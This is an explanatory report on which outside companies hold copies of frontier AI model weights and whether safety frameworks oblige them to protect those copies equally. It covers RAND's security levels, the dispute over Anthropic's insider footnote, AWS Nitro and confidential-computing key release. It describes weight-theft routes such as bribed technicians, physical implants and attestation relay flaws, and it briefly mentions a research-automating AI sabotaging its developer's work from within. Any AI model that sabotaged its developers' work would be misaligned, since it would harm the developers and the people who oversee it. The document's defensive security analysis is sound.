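# Third-party holders of AI model weights: what developers' safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice require

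## Who holds copies of a frontier model, and how to tell whether they must protect them equally

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They encode nearly everything the model can do, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, do not keep every copy of the weights on their own premises. Some copies are held by cloud hosts, which rent out the data centres where developers train or run their models. Others are held by serving partners, which offer the model to their own customers from their own infrastructure. Both are weight holders, meaning outside organisations that store or run a copy of the weights on their machines.

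Since 2023, several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which safeguards they apply as their models become more dangerous. The EU also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Both contain commitments to protect model weights from theft. Such a commitment loses much of its value if a thief can take the same weights from a partner with weaker security. So it matters whether partners must provide equivalent protection, meaning security that stops the same attackers as the security the developer promises for its own copies.

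### Why a stolen copy cannot be recalled

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It singles out the weights largely because stealing them spares a thief the cost of developing the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting the research behind them. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and needs computing power to run it, which the report priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The stolen model then works without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

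The size of a frontier model's weights offers some protection, because they can fill terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. But the report warns against relying on this too heavily, because a copy compressed to four bits per number still performs decently, and a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities.

A developer can't cancel stolen weights as it would a stolen password, because the stolen file keeps working whatever the developer does to the original. The developer may not know about the theft, since a skilled attacker can copy the file and leave without altering it, as SecurityWeek pointed out. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, writing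 about models whose developers release the weights openly, noted that misuse is harder to monitor when a model runs locally. It also said that takedown requests are more useful for large models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Such requests would not stop a thief who runs the model on private hardware.

### How the weights reach other companies' machines

A model uses its weights to compute every token it produces, so the chips running it need the weights in memory. Encryption protects the weights on disk and as they cross a network, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them to compute. Serving a model therefore usually leaves a readable copy on the serving machine. Confidential computing aims to change this by using hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. To find out who holds a copy, one has to know whose machines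 run the model, because the company that bills the customer may be using another company's machines.

Partners come near the weights in four main ways, and the division of control differs in each.

- A developer rents a cloud for training. The weights come into being on the host's hardware, while the developer runs the software. Intermediate versions saved during training are copies too, and people forget about them.
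- A developer serves its model through a cloud's own product. Customers find the model in the cloud's catalogue and pay the cloud, but the developer may still operate the model, on the cloud's machines or on others.
- A developer gives a partner a copy to run. The partner operates the model, and the developer may have no way into the system.
- A developer gives a contractor access without a copy. The contractor might configure servers or watch for security alerts, and its staff hold logins or door passes that an attacker can exploit.

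Attackers can reach model weights through a contractor that holds no copy. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. The hacking group Lapsus$ got in through one of Okta's vendors and from there gained access to 366 companies.

It can be hard to tell these arrangements apart from outside, as with Anthropic's Claude models. On 18 November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that customers of Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, would get access to Claude. Anthropic said this made Claude the only frontier model on all three of the most prominent clouds, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. It also committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, while Amazon remained its primary cloud provider and training partner.

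Amazon is the clearest example of a partner running its own copy of a model. Its cloud division, AWS, sells Claude through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon deploys each provider's models inside its own network, in accounts that the provider cannot access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so Amazon has continued to serve Claude models released in 2026.

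The evidence for Google is indirect. Habryka (2025) reasoned in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that because Google offers Claude in many regions, its data centres there must hold the weights. This is plausible, but a list of the regions where Google offers Claude does not prove that the weights are stored in each one.

On the day of the announcement, the same essay drew the same conclusion about Microsoft, probably prematurely. In April 2026 a Foundry user, Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, cited Microsoft documentation under which Anthropic ran Claude on infrastructure that Anthropic managed, while Microsoft handled identity and billing. The word "managed" doesn't establish who owned the machines. By June, according to both Microsoft and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Claude was hosted on Azure, with Anthropic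 operating the inference (the process of running the model). Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that an Anthropic-hosted option also exists, in which data may leave Azure. So customers can now buy Claude from Microsoft in two ways, and only the Azure-hosted option clearly puts the weights on Microsoft's hardware.

### RAND's security levels

Many safety frameworks describe their security using the five levels (SL1 to SL5) in RAND's 2024 report. The report defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and lists the measures experts thought necessary to reach it. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2.

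| Level | Attackers the system should stop | What the level requires of suppliers and other outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and wholly untargeted attacks | Ordinary cloud data centres are acceptable |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | The security team reviews every new vendor, and vendors must comply with the organisation's security requirements |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Any supplier that could reach the weights needs security "commensurate" with the developer's |
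| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Third parties never get access to the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware and software come only from in-house teams or extremely reliable sources |

The report judged that SL5 was not achievable in 2024. It also presents its lists as a guide for security teams and states that they are not a standard or compliance regime, so citing a level does not by itself commit a developer to every measure in it. The scheme is still in use, for example in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which adapts it to protect the know-how behind AI systems.

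RAND includes insiders as a threat only from SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Its example of insiders is "company employees", and it does not say whether a cloud host's employees also count. A framework that adopts SL3 therefore has the same ambiguity.

The supplier rule at SL3 is the closest the report comes to requiring equivalent protection. It covers any supplier whose employees, code or services could access sensitive material, and it requires someone to validate the supplier's security. The report does not specify how to do this. The usual legal tool would be a flow-down, a contract term that passes a developer's security duties on to a partner.

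Other SL3 measures fit poorly with ordinary cloud serving. No third-party service may have access to the weights, and the machines that store them may not be shared with other organisations, though sharing is common in the cloud. The cloud network should be one reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud. According to the report, a standard cloud service probably cannot provide the isolation needed at SL4, and any cloud arrangement at that level must give the developer's hardware at least its own room. A developer that claimed SL4 while serving from ordinary cloud regions would need to explain how it met these requirements.

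### Five questions for every document

The report also explains that strong security everywhere else does not prevent theft if a less secure copy exists. Five questions help establish whether a framework or the EU Code addresses this problem.

1. Scope: does the rule reach copies on other companies' machines? Wording about "our systems" may not. The SL2 measure for tracking copies, for instance, covers the organisation's own network, which would leave a partner's copy to the separate rules on vendors.

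2. Standard: must the holder protect the weights as well as the developer does? "Commensurate" security comes close to this. "Appropriate" or "industry-standard" security can be a good deal weaker, particularly when the developer has promised to stop attackers that most companies do not plan for.

3. Proof: must the developer obtain contract terms, audits or technical evidence? A flow-down gives the developer a legal claim if the partner fails, but damages do not bring weights back. An audit shows what the partner had in place when the auditor looked. Attestation, signed evidence from a chip about which software it is running, lets the developer check a machine before releasing secrets to it. RAND, in a separate study of compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power and health care, counted verification and enforcement among the four elements such a regime needs, alongside the requirements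 themselves and capable institutions.

4. Threat: are the holder's own staff and executives among the attackers to be stopped? A partner can have excellent defences against outside hackers and still leave the weights open to its own people.

5. Disclosure: would outsiders learn of a shortfall? Rules on reporting breaches only partly cover this. A partner whose security falls below the promised standard may cause no incident for years, and during that time the public has no way of knowing unless the developer or the partner has to tell someone.

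The fourth question is the one documents most easily blur, and two hypothetical people help to clarify it. The first is a technician at the cloud host who replaces faulty parts in the servers that run the model, and so has a good reason to be in the room and handle the machines. RAND considers that physical access to a system can usually be turned into meaningful access to the information on it, and that encryption alone does not prevent this. At the time of its report, a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control cost $180. Someone else could also recruit the technician. The report's experts estimated a 60 to 80 per cent chance that a capable criminal group could bribe or persuade someone to help if the target had only basic security.

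The host can reduce this risk by vetting its technicians, making them work in pairs, filming the server hall and logging every visit. The developer cannot do these things in someone else's building, so its protection against the technician depends on what it can require of the host and how well it can check that the host complies.

The other person is an executive at the host, who could order a theft without going near a server. In the scenario Habryka describes, staff acting on such an order make small changes to the access logs, or redirect traffic so that a new copy of the model starts up on a different machine. Vetting and cameras are much less useful here because the people who run them ultimately answer to the executive. RAND lists theft approved by an organisation's leaders among its methods of attack, but it means the leaders of the organisation under attack, which here would be the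 developer.

People can disagree about how likely a host's executive is to try this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models themselves, which gives them a possible motive, but discovery would do enormous damage to a business that depends on customers trusting it with their data. Either way, a document can require protection against the technician and exclude the executive, so coverage of the two needs to be checked separately. The word "insider" doesn't settle whether either is covered unless the document specifies whose insiders are meant. Anthropic's failure to specify this led to a public dispute over its cloud hosts.

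## Anthropic's 2025 security standard and the dispute over its cloud hosts

Anthropic first published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The dispute over its cloud hosts concerns version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

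This version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) groups safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. The ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers weight theft, applies to any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed these thresholds unless it can show that the model is well short of them. ASL-2 protects against most opportunistic attackers. ASL-4 would add protection against states, but Anthropic had not yet specified what that would involve.

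### Which attackers Anthropic promised to stop

To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic must show that its measures make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Section 4.2 of the policy lists these attackers as hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

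Anthropic's 2025 security standard does not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, for example by compromising an insider, or about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic excludes these attackers because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they can already do.

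The standard has four criteria. The first three require Anthropic to work out how attackers might reach the weights, follow industry security frameworks and extend them where necessary, and plan audits of its security programme. The fourth requires it to "document" how all relevant models will meet the other criteria even when they run in a partner's environment, which "may have a different set of safeguards". This sentence, which also appeared in the previous version, is the only part of the standard that deals directly with copies of the weights on other companies' machines.

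The dispute arose from an exclusion in footnote 11, which Anthropic attached to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers. Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insider risk there but excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Insiders count as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. All others count as basic.

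About six weeks earlier, the exclusion had been much narrower. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained in the new version's changelog that the weapons danger it had in mind at ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. The "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the weights therefore made little difference. Anthropic saw the main danger from models able to automate research as sabotage of its work from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

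On 23 May, the day after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, accused the company of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute so that it could comply (Greenblatt, 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*). Outsiders did not know how many employees had the relevant access, and he suspected that the share was high. Criminal groups often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so he doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against them without guarding against such employees. He also disputed the reasoning about weapons, because thieves might take a model for its commercial value and the copy could then spread.

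Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the change, but he also offered innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. Throughout, he read the footnote as referring to Anthropic's own employees.

### What the ASL-3 activation report adds about partners

Anthropic described its new protections in a report released with Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. It had not established that Opus 4 needed this level and applied it as a precaution. On partners, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) goes further than the policy, though only in one cell of a table. Partners, it states there, "must implement equivalent security controls". It gives nine examples:

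- multi-factor authentication
- code review by more than one person
- access that depends on a person's role
- checks that nobody has altered the software
- logical separation, which keeps customers' systems apart by software
- protections against insider threats
- audit logs
- penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in
- approval before anyone gets access to a model deployment.

This is the closest Anthropic came in 2025 to promising equivalent protection. The policy requires written documentation from Anthropic, whereas the report specifies what partners have to do. But a partner with every listed control could still stop fewer attackers than Anthropic does if it runs those controls less well. The report doesn't explain who checks the partner or what happens if it falls short. Logical separation is also weaker than RAND's SL3 rule against shared machines. The examples don't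 include physical security, although Anthropic doesn't present them as a complete list.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic considers attacks on cloud infrastructure providers and on its own cloud-hosted servers, but not attacks by a provider. Its examples of physical attacks are office break-ins and coercion of employees, and the physical controls it describes are mostly for offices.

Two of the measures that Anthropic emphasises would do less against a host than against a hacker. The first is two-party control, which requires any employee who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, for permission that later expires. A host's technician who opens up a server does not have to go through these steps. The second is a limit on how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, so that a thief would need a long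 time to send out such a large file. Anthropic has begun to introduce these limits, which it called preliminary. They don't prevent someone from attaching equipment to the server itself, and they may be of little use if the thief's employer runs the network.

When Anthropic announced the protections, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats. It therefore regarded the people it had excluded as a problem to work on, but did not promise to solve it at ASL-3.

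### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, posted the essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* there on 18 November 2025. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same text one or two months earlier. His argument has five steps.

1. Anthropic promised to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
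2. The exclusions don't cover these teams. "Insiders" means people who work at Anthropic, and the three companies are not among the ten or so exceptionally capable groups.
3. Claude's weights are in many of the hosts' ordinary data centres, which lack the extensive precautions of high-security government clouds.
4. A senior executive at a host could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines there.
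5. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all five are right, some of the attackers Anthropic promised to stop could succeed, and Anthropic is violating its policy. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could watch the hosts' cameras or see entry logs that the hosts could not alter. Even if it could, he argued, it would have to rely on the hosts to tell it where the machines were and what the cameras covered.

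He complained that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised. He did not think its choice was very reckless, and he was not sure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He also did not think a theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three hosts had an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He expected the resulting scandal to be about as large as the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

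Some readers found the scenario absurd, including the entrepreneur Max Hodak, who told Habryka on Twitter that Microsoft would not send spies into a data centre. He said the theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives would go to prison, and the company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka asked him to imagine that 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude's weights made this 10 per cent more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was under 10 per cent.

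If the 10 per cent means percentage points, the theft would add about 3 per cent to Microsoft's value on average. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, it would be worthwhile only if exposure reduced the company's value by less than about 30 per cent. This calculation leaves out the executives' fear of prison. The example therefore makes a theft conceivable under rather special conditions, which Habryka thought could arise within months.

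These numbers are one person's guesses, but the allegation that Anthropic breached its standard does not depend on them, because the standard is about whether Anthropic's measures would stop the listed attackers. An attacker's lack of motive makes theft less likely but does not strengthen those measures.

### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, created an account on the forum to reply. He wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including cloud environments. He said it had made no exceptions for any of the hosts Habryka named, and that he would agree it was in violation if it had. He added that Anthropic would eventually "do so" for ASL-4 and above, which could mean either extending the protections or making exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

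Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's backing. He accepted that, if so, Anthropic was meeting its commitment. By Habryka's account, Clinton made further comments off the record and replied briefly that the concern was addressed by the 14 May amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders. Clinton did not publicly claim that the hosts could not take the weights.

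Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, likewise said publicly that the amendment put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He described this as separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also doubted that the hosts have teams whose job is to steal from partners with executives' approval, or that executives would agree to this, at least until AI is far more capable.

Clinton and Karnofsky can both be right. Anthropic can apply the same standard in a host's data centre as on its own systems, and that standard can leave certain attackers out of scope in both places, such as people who already have access. In a host's data centre, those people work for the host, which is also Anthropic's competitor, so the same standard leaves Anthropic with a different risk there.

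### Why the meaning of "insider" decides the case

Karnofsky defended his reading of the footnote by citing a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorised access pose similar problems wherever they work. He also argued that a company has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them, so further protection against them adds relatively little. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough to address that threat. He acknowledged that his reading might be unusual and said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

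Habryka answered that he had talked to between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that nobody outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's definition natural. Claude and Google's Gemini also agreed with him. This is not strong evidence, since he chose the people and asked the questions himself. He was about 75 per cent confident that a neutral third party would side with him. He also pointed out that if "insider" includes the heads of partner companies, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to its competitors' chief executives without breaking its policy.

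They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition counted about 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, while Habryka and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside it. He did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

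But as Habryka pointed out, the footnote is about access to systems that process the weights. A data-centre manager may have physical access to such a machine without permission to access the weights on it. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but was still not sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote as it did. He guessed, without much confidence, that people who could log in to the machines but had no authorised access to the weights would find it quite hard to get them out.

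In his last substantive comment, Karnofsky said he considered the attackers in scope to include partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that this was not his call and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He also said that a theft by someone out of scope would still be a security incident.

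By then there were three readings of the footnote, and they give different results for the technician who repairs a host's servers and for the executive who orders a theft.

| Reading of footnote 11 | The host's technician | The host's executive |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders are Anthropic's own staff (Habryka) | In scope if an espionage team or criminal group recruits the technician; no listed group fits a technician acting alone | In scope, as the head of a corporate espionage effort |
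| Insiders include partners' staff, and access to the machines is enough to exclude them (the footnote's wording, applied to partners) | Out of scope | Out of scope if the executive can get access to the machines |
| Insiders include partners' staff, but only authorised access to the weights excludes them (Karnofsky's later comments) | In scope | Out of scope only if the executive has authorised access |

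Karnofsky's first and last positions are hard to reconcile. Habryka's scenario involves a team with physical access to the machines and presumably no authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky first called the scenario out of scope, but his last comment seems to put the team back in scope. The two positions are consistent if someone with authorised access takes part, or if the hosts' top executives count as having it. Habryka guessed that Anthropic meant the latter, which would make Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, insiders. Karnofsky replied that several things in that message were wrong or missed his meaning, but that he preferred not to go through them all. The exchange ended there, and Habryka still doubted that Anthropic was protected against everyone Karnofsky had placed in scope.

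Neither of them settled what happens if a criminal gang bribes the technician. Organised crime is in scope, but the technician is not if the exclusion is read literally and covers partners' staff. Anthropic expressly excludes attacks by state programmes that work by compromising an insider, but it has no matching exclusion for criminals. That difference could suggest that Anthropic must stop the gang however it gets in, but this reading would restore much of the protection that the amendment removed.

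### How well each step holds up

The claim that corporate espionage teams are in scope is correct, because Anthropic lists them in both the policy and the activation report and makes no exception for partners.

The text supports Habryka's reading of "insider". The footnote explains the phrase "internal employees", and in the changelog Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing the small number of employees who could steal the weights. Its ASL-2 standard covers its workforce, including the insider risk programme, separately from vendors and suppliers. In the activation report, Anthropic asks partners for protections against insider threats, so it evidently considers a partner's staff insiders of some kind. But it would be odd to ask partners to guard against these people if the exclusion was meant to cover them.

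Under the policy, if a passage is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and tries to clarify the passage in the next update. Anthropic could therefore adopt Karnofsky's reading without breaking its own rules. Neither Karnofsky nor Clinton mentioned a decision by either officer. Habryka conceded that the company's position, though it stretched the word, was "not wholly inconsistent".

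The exclusion of about ten highly capable groups weakens Habryka's argument more than he acknowledged. He argued that the exclusion didn't apply to cloud hosts because they would not need a new attack built on unknown flaws. But Anthropic excludes these groups for their capabilities, regardless of the method they use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might well qualify, because they have enormous resources and employ many skilled security researchers.

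Anthropic's reason for the exclusion applies to them too, since Claude would add little to the harm that companies building their own advanced models could already do. Habryka's better point is that if these companies qualify, so do many others, which would make the list much longer than ten. Anthropic did not define "state-level resourcing", so it is unclear from the text whether they qualify. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on this exclusion in the public exchange.

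It is well established that Amazon held Anthropic's model weights in its data centres, and likely that Google did, but doubtful that Microsoft did when Habryka wrote. Habryka inferred that the data centres were ordinary ones, but Anthropic might have arranged special precautions that it doesn't disclose. In a postscript, he added that Microsoft's security was generally known to be worse than Amazon's or Google's, so much less capable attackers might now be able to get the weights. He stressed that he was not confident of this, and he gave no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation.

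An executive could order people into a server hall, but they would still have to find the right machines and get past the host's own controls, and any of them could later report it. Another forum user objected that Habryka had not examined the safeguards a host might already have. Anthropic could, for example, have checked Amazon's protections against its own staff and found them sufficient. Habryka offered to bet at two to one that an independent expert would agree with him, and said that the one or two Anthropic employees he had asked did not seem to think the company was safe from senior people at its hosts. That is weak evidence, especially since the employees were not up to date on the details.

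Habryka also relied on a paper about confidential computing that Anthropic had written with the security company Irregular. It sets out what a data centre would need to protect weights even from people with physical access, and he inferred that Anthropic's hosts did not have these protections yet. He may well be right, but the paper does not list the protections those hosts already have. Whether hardware can keep a host out at all is a technical question that can't be settled by the wording of the policy.

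A breach is therefore possible, but Habryka's evidence does not show that it is probable, as he claims. Anthropic would be in breach only if the hosts fall outside the exclusion for highly capable groups and it had no effective undisclosed safeguards. His case is stronger as a criticism of the drafting, because Anthropic's staff believed they had excluded a threat that most readers would have thought the policy covered.

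Habryka proposed three fixes. He most wanted an explicit exception for major cloud hosts. Failing that, he wanted a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least a definition of "insider". The exception would not have made the weights safer, but it would have made clear to the public that Anthropic was not promising to stop its hosts.

### The five questions applied to version 2.2

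1. Scope: yes, the policy reaches copies on other companies' machines. The fourth criterion covers all relevant models "deployed" in a partner's environment. That word fits a model serving customers better than one still in training on a rented cloud, but Anthropic also says that its security standards protect models from development to deployment. Contractors who have access without a copy come under the ASL-2 rule that Anthropic must regularly review the security of vendors and suppliers.

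2. Standard: largely yes. The partner may use different safeguards, but the model has to meet the same criteria, and the activation report calls for equivalent controls. Both documents rest on the same list of attackers, however, so a partner has no duty to stop anyone whom Anthropic has excluded for itself.

3. Proof: weak. Anthropic has to document how the criteria will be met, and its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major deployment contracts for consistency with the policy. No clause requires a flow-down, an inspection of the partner or attestation. One could argue that audits must extend to partners, because they are among the criteria that a partner-held model has to meet, but Anthropic does not spell this out. If it cannot meet the standard even with interim measures, the policy's last resort is to delete the weights. Anthropic cannot enter the accounts in which Amazon runs Claude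 for Bedrock, so it would need Amazon to delete that copy.

4. Threat: disputed, for both the technician and the executive. The answer depends on whose staff count as insiders and on what kind of access excludes them, and Anthropic's public replies did not settle who counts as authorised.

5. Disclosure: mostly at Anthropic's discretion. The company promises to publish summaries of its safeguards reports and, from time to time, information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. Its board must hear promptly about any non-compliance that poses a material risk, but Anthropic has no specific duty to tell the public that a partner has fallen short. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not cover whether the security works, so a partner could fall below the standard without the reviewer noticing.

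## Whether technical safeguards can protect weights from the company hosting them

A contract that promises equivalent protection provides little security if the host can read everything on its own machines. Cloud companies and chipmakers have tried to prevent this. Amazon builds servers that its own staff cannot log in to, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips that support confidential computing. These safeguards are much stronger against a host's staff trying to gain access through software than against someone who can physically open the server.

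### Amazon's Nitro design and NCC Group's review

Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to divide one physical server among several customers. Typical hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, as the Amazon engineer Anthony Liguori explained in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. Amazon instead uses Nitro, a combination of hardware and software that underlies all its modern rented servers. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes three parts: separate cards that handle storage and networking, a minimal hypervisor that no one can log in to, and a security chip that guards against unauthorised changes to the server's built-in software.

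AWS claims that no person or system can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine (the customer's share of the server) or reach data on its encrypted disks. Maintenance staff, however senior, can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Because of these limits, Amazon's engineers sometimes can't diagnose a rare fault on the live server and have to reproduce it on test hardware. According to Wilson, Amazon has also made the limits on its staff a contractual commitment by writing them into its service terms.

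In late 2022 Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design of its Nitro System. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of NCC's report, assesses seven of Amazon's claims, including that no employee can log in to a server, that administrative commands can't reach customer content, and that servers run only tested and signed software. The reviewers found no gap in the design that would undermine any of the seven claims. They also concluded that a malicious employee could not add unauthorised functions to the system, even with an operator's or a developer's access.

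The review was based mostly on interviews with Nitro engineers and Amazon's own documents. NCC did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that Amazon had built what the documents described. It did not assess the hypervisor's code, the Nitro cards or the physical security of the data centres. Nor did it examine how well the cards and the start-up process would withstand an attacker with physical access, although one forum user in the dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts cited the review to argue that access to the server hall would not help a thief.

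NCC also gave no assurance about changes that Amazon might later choose, or be forced, to make. This matters if an executive orders a theft, because Amazon can alter its own design. NCC reasoned in part that Amazon and its staff have nothing to gain from reading customers' data. That is persuasive for a hospital's records, but less so for the weights of a model that competes with Amazon's own.

Amazon has since dealt with part of the gap between design and implementation. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi announced a mathematical proof that the code separating virtual machines from each other and from Amazon's operators works as specified. The proof covers the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Amazon offers the verified code on servers with its Graviton5 processor, but Saidi does not mention the AI chips that run large models. The proof also assumes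 that the hardware works correctly, so it does not cover physical tampering.

Amazon relies on guards, cameras, biometric checks and logs to protect against physical tampering. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* adds that authorised staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the server floor. These are sensible safeguards against a dishonest technician, but Amazon operates all of them itself.

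Nitro protects a customer's virtual machine from the people who maintain Amazon's servers. Anthropic is the customer when it rents servers directly, but Amazon runs the Bedrock copy of Claude in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, so Amazon is the account holder there. Nitro should still keep out the maintenance staff, but Amazon would need other controls for the people who run the Bedrock accounts, and NCC's seven claims do not cover those controls.

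### How confidential computing releases the weights

Confidential computing is meant to let the developer check the host's machine for itself. The model runs in an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory is closed to all other software, including the host's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the paper that critics cited in the dispute, describes how the weights would get there. (Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular.)

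1. The developer encrypts the weights and places the file in the host's ordinary storage. A thief who copies it can't use it without the key.
2. The host starts an agreed loading program in an enclave. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this software and signs it, which produces the attestation. The signed document also contains a temporary public key, which anyone can use to lock a message that only this enclave can open.
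3. The enclave sends the attestation to a key server. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer approved.
4. If they match, the key server locks the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host's software passes the message along but can't open it.
5. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

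AI chips do most of the calculation, so the protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection covers the weights in the memory of both the main processor and the AI chips, and on the links between them. The AI chip also provides its own attestation. A host can attach a chip without these features to the main processor's enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights then travel to the chip unencrypted.

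A valid attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. An approved program that contains a function for exporting the weights will still pass the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the developer and the host to be able to inspect the source code. They also recommend a build process that both can repeat, to confirm that the finished program matches the code they inspected.

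Attestation also does not normally show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine machine to a compromised one without the user noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

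*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a second signed statement showing that the machine belongs to a recognised cloud company. This would help against a thief who sets up a machine somewhere else. But the proposal assumes that the cloud company won't attack its own hardware because doing so would damage its reputation, so it doesn't help a developer who is worried about the host.

The arrangement protects the developer only if the host cannot make the key server release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the server.

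| Location of the key server | Protection from the host | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account on the host's cloud | Weak: the host can bypass the access rules and use the server to decrypt the weights | Anyone who takes over the account can also grant themselves access |
| A machine the developer controls | Better: the host can't edit the rules | The developer must build the server securely and protect its connection to the enclave |
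| Inside the enclave | Strongest: the key never leaves protected memory | Some enclaves have no permanent storage, which makes a key server hard to build |

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, but it doesn't protect the weights from a host the developer doesn't trust. According to the paper, the same is true of any key server that someone other than the developer controls and that only software rules protect. RAND's SL4 and SL5 in effect require a key server inside the enclave.

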